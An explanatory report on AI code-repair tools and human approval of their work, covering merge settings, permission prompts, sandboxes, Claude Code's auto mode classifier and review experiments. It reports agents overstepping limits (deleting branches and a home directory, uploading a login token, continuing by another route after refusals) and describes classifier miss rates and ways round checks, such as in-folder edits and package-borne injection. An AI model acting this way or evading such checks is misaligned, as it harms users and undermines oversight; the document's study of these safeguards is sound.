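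Kaplan reports in *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix* that developers merged over 35% of Autofix's changes into their pull requests. The rest, perhaps almost two thirds, were not necessarily wrong, since a developer may have fixed the bug another way, disagreed that it was a bug, or abandoned the whole pull request. Still, a team that accepts every fix automatically would presumably merge many changes of the kind that developers elsewhere chose to leave out.

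Kaplan also reports that developers resolved 76% of Bugbot's findings before merging, up from 52%, and Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* later put the figure at 78%. Kaplan takes the rise as a sign of fewer false alarms. That's plausible, but the figure would also rise if developers became more willing to accept a ready-made fix without checking whether the problem was real.

### Where the default line sits

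| Tool | Who starts a repair | Who edits | Automatic checks | Who merges | Who can switch it on or off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SapFix (2018) | Software, after a crash | Software | Compiles; crash gone; no new crash | An engineer has the last word | Facebook, for its own code |
| Copilot Autofix | Software for alerts in pull requests; a developer for older ones | A model drafts; a developer applies | The project's usual checks, once the developer applies the fix | The developer, under the project's rules | On by default; administrators can disable it |
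| Agentic autofix | A developer, or a team's script | Copilot | Reruns CodeQL | A person, starting from a draft | Administrators |
| CodeMender (October 2025) | Google's researchers | The agent | Program analysis, fuzzing, comparison with old code, a model's critique | Maintainers, after the researchers' review | Google; not yet on general release |
| Bugbot Autofix, new branch | Software, after a review | A cloud agent | Tests in a virtual machine | The developer takes the fix; the project's rules govern the rest | Administrators set a default; developers can override it |
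| Bugbot Autofix, existing branch | Software, after a review | A cloud agent | Tests in a virtual machine | The fix joins the branch at once; the project's rules govern the rest | Administrators set a default; developers can override it |
| AI Cyber Challenge systems | Software | Software | Each team's own checks, then the organizers' | Nobody; the patches earned points | The contest's rules required full automation |

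L3 is the usual default for code in real use. Software increasingly starts the repair as well as writing it, but adding the patch to the shared code remains a separate step that a person normally takes. Copilot Autofix requires more approval, since a developer has to apply the change even to a branch. Bugbot's direct setting requires the least approval of the commercial options, but it still adds the fix only to a pull request.

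That "normally" depends on the project, because most of these tools do not control the merge. In *How to create auto merge pr automation*, a Cursor user who had set up several bots complained that every pull request sat waiting for review. The reply was that Cursor's automations had no built-in merge tool, but the user could turn on GitHub's auto-merge with few or no checks. Leaving a merge tool out of the repair tool is therefore a weak safeguard. Pull requests from OpenAI's coding agent Codex can be auto-merged in the same way. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) describes how Codex can also review other pull requests and take on recurring work.

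### Letting software give the approval

A project can block that route by requiring an approval before any merge. Until recently a person had to give that approval, but several companies now offer software whose approval counts. In every review, Copilot now assesses whether the pull request is ready. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can also let Copilot submit an approval that satisfies the project's rule. This is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Any new commit cancels the approval.

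In a project that requires one approval, Cursor's agent could open a pull request with a fix, Copilot could approve it, and auto-merge could add it to the shared code. Each company could accurately describe its product as one step in a process that people control, but no person would have read the patch. A few settings, possibly chosen by different people for different reasons, would have let software decide to accept it.

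Cursor sells an approval agent for low-risk changes. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, the agent scores the risk of a pull request, reads the team's policy files, and can wait about eight minutes for Bugbot and a security agent to finish. If either reports something that needs human review, the approval agent withholds approval. A pull request cannot loosen the rules for its own approval, because if it edits a policy file, the agent applies the old version or leaves the decision to a person.

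A team can add its own conditions, such as allowing approval only when a colleague has already agreed to the approach in a chat thread. A person still makes a decision, but does so before the code is written, so the colleague approves the approach without seeing the patch.

The settings can interact in ways an administrator might not expect. If Bugbot skips a commit, the approval agent decides without its findings, and Bugbot skips later commits when a team has set it to run only once per pull request. A fix that Autofix pushes after that first review could therefore be approved without a second review by Bugbot. Auto-merge can also go ahead after Bugbot finds bugs, even if the team requires Bugbot's check before merging. By default the check comes back as "neutral" when Bugbot finds bugs, and Cursor warns that this does not block anything. To block the merge, the team has to configure the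 check to fail.

cubic's *Auto-approval* describes a similar product from a smaller company. It is meant for documentation, changes that affect only tests, small configuration edits and other low-risk work. Like Copilot's approvals, it starts switched off. A team can first run it in a "shadow mode", in which it submits no real approvals, and so compare its choices with those of human reviewers before relying on it.

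Usually only administrators can change these settings. GitHub lets a large company forbid Copilot's approvals everywhere or leave the choice to each of its organizations, which can in turn leave it to individual projects. On Cursor's Enterprise plan, only team administrators can edit the approval agent, but on its Team plan every member can, including the developer whose pull request is waiting for approval.

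## Approving an agent's commands while it works

A repair agent can do damage before anyone has a patch to review, because it runs commands while debugging. To reproduce the wholesaler's missing discount, an agent might install packages, start the pricing service, reset the test database and enter an order for 100 kg. If a settings file points to the live database by mistake, the reset deletes real orders, and rejecting the patch later won't restore them.

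*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, lists accidents of this kind at the company. Agents there have deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to a computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. In each case the agent was working on the user's task but went further than the user intended.

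*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the command line treats "~" as shorthand for that directory. In 42% of the cases with actual or demonstrated harm, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Among cases where the researchers could determine whether the harm was reversible, it was permanent in 40%. People rarely write public reports about agents that behaved well, so the reports can show how such damage happens but not how often.

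### Prompts, allow-lists, sandboxes and no checks

The simplest control is the permission prompt, which Claude Code's manual mode shows before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) or use the network. The prompt protects users only if they read the command and understand what it will do. An agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, so many users look for ways to reduce the number of prompts.

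Users can approve commands in advance with an allow-list, a set of commands that the agent may run without asking. This works well for narrow rules, such as allowing one code formatter. Broader rules are risky because the text of a command often reveals little about its effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean && make", which is routinely used to delete old build files and recompile a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one example project it removes only files that the compiler can recreate, but in the other it removes the source code and its history. The command looks the same in both projects, whether a user is adding it to an allow-list or reading it in a prompt. Lists of forbidden commands have a similar weakness, since an agent that can't use the standard delete command can delete the same file with a line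 of Python.

In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files the agent's commands can change and which servers they can contact, even if a reviewer misjudges a command. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a sandbox needs both limits, because an agent with open network access could send out a stolen key, and an agent with free access to files could break out of the sandbox. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval only when it needs to go outside.

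Repair work can't always be done inside a sandbox, though. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites and builds, which repair agents almost always need. Many tools then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also does little to protect the files inside it, since an agent that can write to the project folder can delete everything in it.

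Finally, a user can skip the checks altogether. Claude Code's option for this is called "dangerously-skip-permissions". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced an alternative in March 2026, advised against using the option outside isolated environments. Skipping the checks is a reasonable way to run a repair agent on a disposable machine with no passwords and no route to the company's servers, but on a developer's laptop the agent can access everything the developer can. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

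### What people do with prompts and plans

Many users skip the checks. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. About half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written their own rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules cover anything run through Python or a similar language, which amounts to allowing nearly everything. Users approve 97% of the prompts they do get.

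That 97% approval rate doesn't prove much by itself, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. OpenAI offers a mode in which a separate agent, instead of the user, judges Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. Boredom presumably doesn't affect this agent's decisions, and OpenAI reports that it approves around 99% of what it reviews.

Developers' accounts of their own habits are better evidence of approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. (They could choose more than one answer.) A third said they had become less careful over time, and the real share is probably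 higher. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss the prompts. Salerno and colleagues caution against tools that treat repeated approvals as a sign of what the user wants.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code, writes out the changes it proposes, and normally can't edit the source until the user approves. Users reject 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate for commands. Rejecting a plan is often just a way to ask for a better one, and the option on the screen reads "No, keep planning". A plan also contains more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder. The difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't measure how much more alert to danger users are when they read a plan.

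Even so, the gap suggests that people pay attention when they are asked a question they can answer. The wholesaler's developer can see at once that a plan to lower the discount threshold to 99 kg is wrong. But when a one-line command appears halfway through a debugging session, the same developer may not know why the agent proposed it or which files it will affect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, found that prompts for single commands dominate current products and usually give the user the least information. A plan also comes before the work starts, when the developer isn't in the middle of something else.

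Refusing a plan has a clearer meaning than refusing a command, because it lets the developer reject the whole approach. Refusing a command rules out only that command, and the agent may try a substitute. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals.

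But approving a plan can't replace checking the commands. Someone could reasonably approve the plan "Reset the test database and reproduce the bug" without knowing that the settings point to the live database. It seems best to ask people about the aim and scope of a repair and to check most of the individual commands some other way.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic wants a model to check the commands through a feature called auto mode, which decides on actions that would otherwise prompt the user for approval. The most striking evidence for auto mode comes from Anthropic's experiment comparing it with people.

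Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

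The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). A tester had approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked. Testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had served as a second check after auto mode, they would have caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, a small benefit for interrupting someone all day.

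Early in a session, the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would explain the drop but can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Sending people fewer prompts might help a little, but it probably wouldn't make them good at judging commands.

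Developers may well do better on their own machines. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing terrible could happen in a test environment. The vendor was also working for Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and has an interest in fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that business users who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Only a very large effect would close a gap of 75 percentage points, so auto mode probably beats the average person clicking through prompts. But 13.6% is a bad estimate of how often an engineer responsible for a company's database would stop a command that might destroy it.

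The wording of the prompts may also matter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on every action saw prompts that explained each one in plain language, and they blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. About 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. When a model handled the safe-looking actions and sent the rest to the participant, the blocking rate was similar, at 53.9%.

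A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, much as a developer writes an allow-list, and blocked less than either of the other groups. This group chose "ask" for 81% of its rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. Yan's results don't contradict Anthropic's, because judging 18 short descriptions of emails and purchases is far easier than supervising a debugging session, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. But they do weaken the case that the testers alone were to blame for their poor results.

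Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, caused by actions the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

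This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Someone about to work on a production database may well switch to manual approval, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily. And the grading model may have made mistakes that a person familiar with the project would not.

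### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. The first covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own rules allow. These run without a check, but while auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder, which also run without a check because the user can review them later through version control, which records changes to the code. All other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, go to the classifier, a separate model that decides whether to approve them in place of the user.

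The classifier receives the user's messages and a record of the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations because they could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also leaves out the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have hidden instructions. The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast, gives a single yes or no, and has instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass it. If it blocks an action, a slower second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision.

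When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and is supposed to look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If nobody is there to ask, as in a script that repairs bugs overnight, the run ends. By default, the classifier also blocks pushing code straight to a project's main branch or deploying it to production, so auto mode doesn't by itself remove the later review of the finished patch.

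Anthropic published error rates for this design in March 2026. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, the fast stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the reasoning stage cut that to 0.4%. But the reasoning stage also let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases Anthropic had collected of agents overstepping what the user wanted, the fast stage alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

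A false alarm usually leads to just one retry, while a miss can destroy a database. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then wrongly treated something the user had said as approval. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. Anthropic said it had not found a rewording of the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

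In the same post, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action. The August experiment suggests that the second group is small, but it doesn't overturn Anthropic's judgment. Anthropic has also strengthened the system since March, for example by giving the classifier information about uncommitted work before a command that could discard it. By late November 2026 the default classifier was a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, so the March rates may no longer hold.

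### Tests by outsiders

An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found larger gaps. It tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the risk was not, and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks, and agents often used such edits when the command they expected to use was unavailable. Of the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

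Ji and colleagues deliberately made the requests ambiguous, and they don't think their result contradicts the 17% that Anthropic measured on its own cases. Most of a repair agent's work is surely clearer, but bug reports are often vague, and "get rid of the old test data" is the sort of request a tired developer types. The reliance on version control is also a weak point, because projects commonly exclude certain files from it, including those that hold passwords, so there is no earlier copy to restore if an agent overwrites one.

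Wu and colleagues compared several automated approvers on 682 tasks where following a legitimate request carelessly would cause harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of the tasks with no approval and in 14.8% with auto mode. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so these numbers don't measure the product Anthropic's customers use. The results do suggest that a model has trouble judging a command from its text.

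The researchers' own approver, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and records its effects, including which files it changes and which servers it tries to contact. A model then checks whether those effects fit the user's request. If they don't, Caper restores the earlier state. With Caper, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm. When the researchers used it in Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, 10.0% did. In the "make clean" example, Caper could detect that the source code had disappeared and restore it. The sandbox blocks network access because Caper can't retrieve anything that has already left the machine, but some repairs need that access.

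In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, the developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe. He points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could catch an attack in which a malicious package tells the agent to download some files before running the tests, and the download command steals the user's data. A classifier would treat the command as routine, and a person probably would too.

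Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. For the wholesaler, that means not leaving the live database's password where the agent can find it. The mistaken reset then fails even if nobody notices the mistake. This seems the better protection wherever a team can manage it, though some bugs appear only in the live system.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, it was the built-in default for interactive command-line sessions on every plan. The company still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is slightly at odds with Anthropic's own experiment, which found that people were very bad at such reviews. It makes more sense if the person is reviewing a few commands on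 a familiar system rather than hundreds on an unfamiliar one.

A Claude Code user can leave auto mode on and write a rule that still forces a prompt for particular commands, such as any that touch the production database. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a rare prompt for such a command would probably get more attention than the fiftieth request to run the tests. The 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command among routine ones, so their results can't show how well a developer would handle a prompt that appears only when something important is at risk.

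## What people add when they review or steer a fix

To find mistakes that the tests missed in a finished patch, a reviewer has to read the code and think about what it should do. Several experiments have measured how well people do this, mostly with students and with outdated repair tools or models.

### Debugging with a suggested patch

Eladawy and colleagues gave 40 computer science students four real bugs each from open-source Java projects, with about 30 minutes per bug. For one bug, each student had only the project's tests. For the others, the student also got a suggested patch, which was the project developers' own fix, a correct patch from a repair tool, or an incorrect patch from a repair tool that still passed every test. The students didn't know which kind they had, but the researchers warned them that a patch could pass all the tests without fixing the bug.

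| Suggestion | Student's patch was correct | Passed the tests but was wrong | Failed a test | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, from the developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(The students completed 160 sessions. The table adds up to 169 because the tool and the developers had written the same fix for one bug, so nine sessions count in both of the last two rows.)

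According to the paper, a correct suggestion from a tool raised the odds of success by 14,000%, and a wrong one cut them by 65%. Odds are successes divided by failures, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. Without a suggestion, 15 sessions succeeded and 25 did not. With a wrong suggestion, 8 succeeded and 32 did not. The odds ratio is therefore

(8/32) / (15/25) = 0.25 / 0.6 ≈ 0.42,

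which is a fall of 58%. The paper's 65% comes from a statistical model that also allows for differences between students and between bugs.

For correct suggestions from a tool, the same calculation gives an odds ratio of about 73, and the model gives 140. The success rate rose from 37.5% without any suggestion to 98%, which is about 2.6 times as high. At one point the paper mistakenly describes the ratio of 140 as meaning that these students were 140 times as likely to succeed. When almost nobody fails, odds ratios become very large, and one result can change them a lot. If one more student had failed, the ratio of 73 would have dropped to 36.

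The 65% figure has a different problem. Success fell from 37.5% to 20%, but with so few sessions, a gap of that size could fairly easily arise by chance (p = 0.08). There is much stronger evidence that wrong suggestions led students to submit wrong patches. The number of sessions ending in a patch that passed the tests but was wrong rose from 6 of 40 without a suggestion to 27 of 40 with a wrong one, while far fewer sessions ended with no patch. This is a worse outcome for a project, because a developer who gives up leaves a failing test that everybody can see, while a plausible but wrong patch makes the bug look fixed.

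The students were often suspicious of the wrong suggestions. They rated them 6.05 out of 10 for quality on average, against 8.75 for the tools' correct ones, and one complained of "treating symptoms rather than disease". But their suspicion rarely led to a better patch. In 75% of sessions with a wrong suggestion, the student couldn't properly explain the bug afterwards, compared with 30% of sessions with a correct one. Students who didn't understand the bug submitted the suggestion about three-quarters of the time, whether it was right or wrong. More experienced students were no better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

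By a rough calculation from the table, students like these would fix more bugs with a tool's suggestions than without them if at least 23% of the suggestions were correct, but would submit fewer wrong patches only if at least 68% were correct. Between those percentages, the project gets both more fixed bugs and more wrong patches. The three older repair tools in the figures that Shi and colleagues collected were in that range.

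The students worked alone on unfamiliar code and had to deliver a fix. A maintainer who can simply reject a patch has less reason to accept a doubtful one. The tools (Recoder, SimFix and TBar) are also much weaker than current agents, which would add a fluent explanation of the patch. That explanation might expose a mistake or might just reassure the reader. Still, Eladawy and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment that found the same basic pattern with even older tools and 95 participants, 28 of them engineers. In that experiment, 71% of submitted patches were correct when people had a good suggestion, 48% when they knew only where the bug was, and 33% when they had a bad suggestion.

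### Judging a patch without having to write one

Papotti and colleagues studied review more directly, following a design they published in advance as *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022). In the experiment, 72 master's students judged whether repair tools' patches for seven security flaws in Java programs were correct, partially correct or wrong. Every patch passed its tests. The students recognized 43% of the wrong patches as wrong and called 11% of them correct. They recognized only 24% of the correct patches as correct, which is worse than random guessing among the three answers.

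These reviewers were therefore much more likely to doubt a good patch than to trust a bad one, almost the reverse of the result in the debugging experiment. The difference in the task probably explains much of this, because a student who has to hand in a fix loses something by rejecting the suggestion, while a student filling in a form does not. Most of the student reviewers also had no experience of finding security flaws, so professionals would presumably make fewer of both kinds of mistake.

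Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, tracked the eye movements of 37 students as they reviewed six patches to an open-source charting library. The students accepted or rejected each patch within ten minutes and made the right decision about two-thirds of the time. The researchers randomly varied whether the bug was labelled high or low priority, and whether the patch's author was described as a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a junior one paid $40.

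| Label on the patch | Accepted | Judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 56% | 70% | 449 seconds |
| Low priority | 50% | 63% | 406 seconds |
| Senior author | 54% | 68% | 429 seconds |
| Junior author | 57% | 65% | 420 seconds |

The students spent longer on supposedly high-priority patches than on low-priority ones, and this was the only statistically significant difference. They also looked more closely at the relevant tests for the high-priority patches and rated the patches' overall quality higher. The patch author's seniority changed which parts of the code they looked at but had no clear effect on their decisions.

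Urgency made reviewers slower in this experiment, though one might have expected it to make them careless. But no system was down and no manager was waiting, so the result is weak evidence of how people review fixes in a real emergency. The paper's account of its method may also be unreliable, because one passage describes a different study, in which people fixed bugs with help from a colleague or from GitHub Copilot.

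### What reviewers look for

Reviewers who choose between two sound patches still have clear preferences. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed people four real security flaws in Java programs, each with one patch by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. All the patches passed their tests, and the researchers had also checked them by hand. They analyzed answers from 93 participants (79 master's students and 14 professionals) after excluding people who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks.

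Participants made 372 choices and explained each in their own words. About 45% of the explanations mentioned security, such as how thoroughly the patch checked its input. Ease of understanding the code came up in 36%, handling errors and keeping existing behavior intact in 31%, and ease of maintenance in 20%. Some explanations could count toward several of these categories. When participants had to choose between readability and security, they generally chose security. They said a patch's length mattered less to them than its readability and comments.

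The professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for the students, and were more likely to mention good coding practice. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals assumed the patches were correct because they knew the patches had passed their tests. That assumption was right in this experiment, but it would be dangerous in an ordinary review queue, because a reviewer who concentrates on tidiness once the tests have passed isn't looking for the mistakes that only a person could catch.

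### How a label changes the choice

After each choice, Iannone and colleagues told participants that a person had written one of the two patches and a language model the other, although models had written both. They attributed the chosen patch to the person half the time and to the model the other half. Participants could then change their choice.

| Stated author of the chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | All who switched |
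|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 10 of 158 (6%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 12 of 186 (6%) |
| A language model | 30 of 158 (19%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 32 of 186 (17%) |

Some people will switch whenever they get a second look, roughly 6% judging by how many abandoned a patch labeled as human-written. Labeling the patch as AI-written raised that share by about 11 percentage points. The effect is real but modest, and people kept 83% of their choices after learning that a model had written the patch. Most of the written explanations didn't mention who wrote it.

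The seemingly reassuring results for professionals come from 14 people and four switches, too few to rule out that professionals are as biased as the students. Earlier research doesn't settle the matter either. Iannone and colleagues cite experiments by Ryan and colleagues in which novices were more willing to adopt automatic fixes, while experts preferred human ones.

Both patches in this experiment were sound, so nobody ended up with a worse fix by switching. In Papotti and colleagues' study, some students did end up with worse fixes. After the students had chosen a patch for each flaw, the researchers labelled some patches as coming from a tool built specially for security. The labels were true for one group and false for the other, and both groups adopted more of the labelled patches. Students who saw true labels switched from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times. The real security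 tool had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven flaws, so even an accurate label was a bad guide to quality.

A team could hide a patch's author until the reviewer has reached a verdict, as METR did with its maintainers. This would remove bias for or against the author, but it would also withhold some useful information. For example, if a team has learned that its agent often gets time zones wrong, a reviewer who knows the agent wrote the patch would know to check them.

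### Steering the agent while it works

People can also contribute before a patch is finished. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use the agent in Cursor's code editor on 33 open issues, including bugs and feature requests, in projects they had worked on before. The developers dropped four issues for unrelated reasons and succeeded on 16 of the other 29, meaning that the developer was satisfied with the patch.

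Some developers asked the agent to solve the whole issue in one go. Others split the issue into parts and gave the agent one at a time, moving on when they were happy with the result. In the wholesaler's case, a developer working in steps might ask the agent to reproduce the missing discount, then find the cause, then change the code. Someone who knows that the warehouse sells fractions of a kilogram could mention it before the agent writes "more than 99".

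| What the developer did | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in steps instead of one shot | 83% | 38% |
| Told the agent things it couldn't get from the issue or the test output | 64% (14 of 22) | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Wrote or edited some code by hand | 79% (11 of 14) | 33% (5 of 15) |
| Debugged or tested by hand | 53% (10 of 19) | 60% (6 of 10) |

The developers chose how to work, so these differences may have other causes. One said he trusted the agent with self-contained issues but guided it through those that touched several parts of the code. If others did the same, the stepwise group had harder issues, which makes its advantage more impressive. But developers who knew a project well may also have preferred to work in steps, and they might have succeeded either way. Writing code by hand could be a result of success, since people are more willing to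 polish a patch that nearly works. Hand debugging may look useless in the table because people resort to it when things are going badly. The researchers ran no significance tests, and with only 29 issues, a few different outcomes would have changed the results.

The recordings show more clearly what the developers contributed. One realized from experience with the project that the tests were failing only because they were taking too long. Another asked the agent questions, such as whether a change might have bad consequences, instead of giving it orders. This developer solved the issue and learned about unnecessary type checks elsewhere in the code. Flatly contradicting the agent worked less well, because it tended to give in. A third developer lost confidence in it after noticing that it would undo any change he called wrong.

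This kind of steering takes a lot of a developer's time. Developers who worked in steps wrote an average of 11 prompts per issue, and the others wrote 7. After 84% of all prompts, the developer watched the agent work instead of doing something else.

Nobody checked the finished patches against hidden tests, and the debugging experiment showed that people can be satisfied with a wrong patch. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most of the developers had never used Cursor before. A current agent would surely solve far more than 38% of such issues in one go, so the gap between the two ways of working has probably narrowed. The advantage of telling the agent things that nobody has written down should last longer, because a better model still has no way to find them out.

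### Approving the plan, then the code

Atlassian built a tool called HULA that reads an issue in Jira, the company's issue tracker, and proposes a plan. If an engineer approves the plan, HULA writes the code, and the engineer decides whether to turn it into a pull request. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024) describes a trial on 663 of the company's real issues. HULA produced a plan for 527 of them, and engineers approved 433 of those plans (82%). But of the 376 issues for which HULA wrote code, only 95 (25%) led to a pull request.

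Engineers were thus far more willing to approve a plan than to use the code that followed. A sensible plan can leave out the detail that the code gets wrong. "Correct the discount threshold" is a good plan for both of the wholesaler's patches, including the wrong one. Reviewing the plan can save an engineer from reading code that takes a hopeless approach, but the engineer still needs to read the code that follows an approved plan. The other 281 issues don't all indicate bad code, since an engineer may have copied part of the result, finished the job by hand or lost interest.

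In a separate test on issues that Atlassian's engineers had already resolved, HULA's code averaged 30% similarity to the engineers' own, compared with 45% on open-source projects. The company's issues tended to be shorter. That would fit with Kumar and colleagues' observations, since an agent can't fill the gaps in a two-line issue from memory as a coworker can.

Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports about 900 merged pull requests from the tool, compared with more than 950,000 pull requests submitted by the company's engineers in the previous year. HULA was still a small experiment then, and its results, like the trial's, reflect models from around 2024.

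Facebook's engineers were similarly selective about the patches from SapFix. According to Eladawy and colleagues, developers judged that 48% of its patches fixed the bug correctly but edited half of those by hand, so they found only about a quarter of the patches both correct and usable unchanged. Language models have since made repair tools far more capable, so neither company's numbers are a fair estimate of how many patches engineers would reject today. The numbers do show that engineers with a stake in the code don't approve everything a tool gives them, unlike people who click through permission prompts.

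### Accepting wrong fixes and rejecting right ones

An engineer may reject a patch because it is wrong, because it is ugly, or because they have misread it, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove good judgment. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had once accepted.

Reviewers can thus approve wrong patches or reject right ones, and which mistake matters more depends partly on the agent. Suppose a reviewer stops half of the wrong patches and rejects a tenth of the right ones. These figures are invented, as are the agent and test figures from the earlier example, in which the tests let through a quarter of all wrong patches.

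| Out of 1,000 patches that pass the tests | Agent that is right 30% of the time | Agent that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches | 368 | 27 |
| Wrong patches the reviewer stops | 184 | 14 |
| Right patches the reviewer rejects | 63 | 97 |

With the weaker agent, the reviewer stops about three wrong patches for every right one they reject, but with the stronger agent, they reject about seven right patches for every wrong one they stop. Reviewing the stronger agent's patches could still be worthwhile, because rejecting a right patch usually causes some rework and a delay, while a single wrong patch might expose every customer's address. For a typo in a help page, the review would probably do more harm than good.

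The table also relies on a generous assumption, that the stronger agent's reviewer stays just as alert when only one patch in 37 is wrong. None of these experiments tested that. About half of the suggestions in Eladawy and colleagues' experiment were wrong, and Iannone and colleagues' participants saw no wrong patches. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's study of permission prompts, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands after they had seen more harmless ones. Reading a patch is more absorbing than approving a command, so the decline may be slower, but a reviewer who has just approved 36 good patches in a row has good reason to expect another.

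## Where developers want to keep the decision, and why

Reviewers miss many bad patches, but most developers still want to approve AI's work before it takes effect. Some of their reasons have little to do with catching mistakes. The most detailed evidence comes from Choudhuri and colleagues, who asked developers at Microsoft how much work they would hand over to AI.

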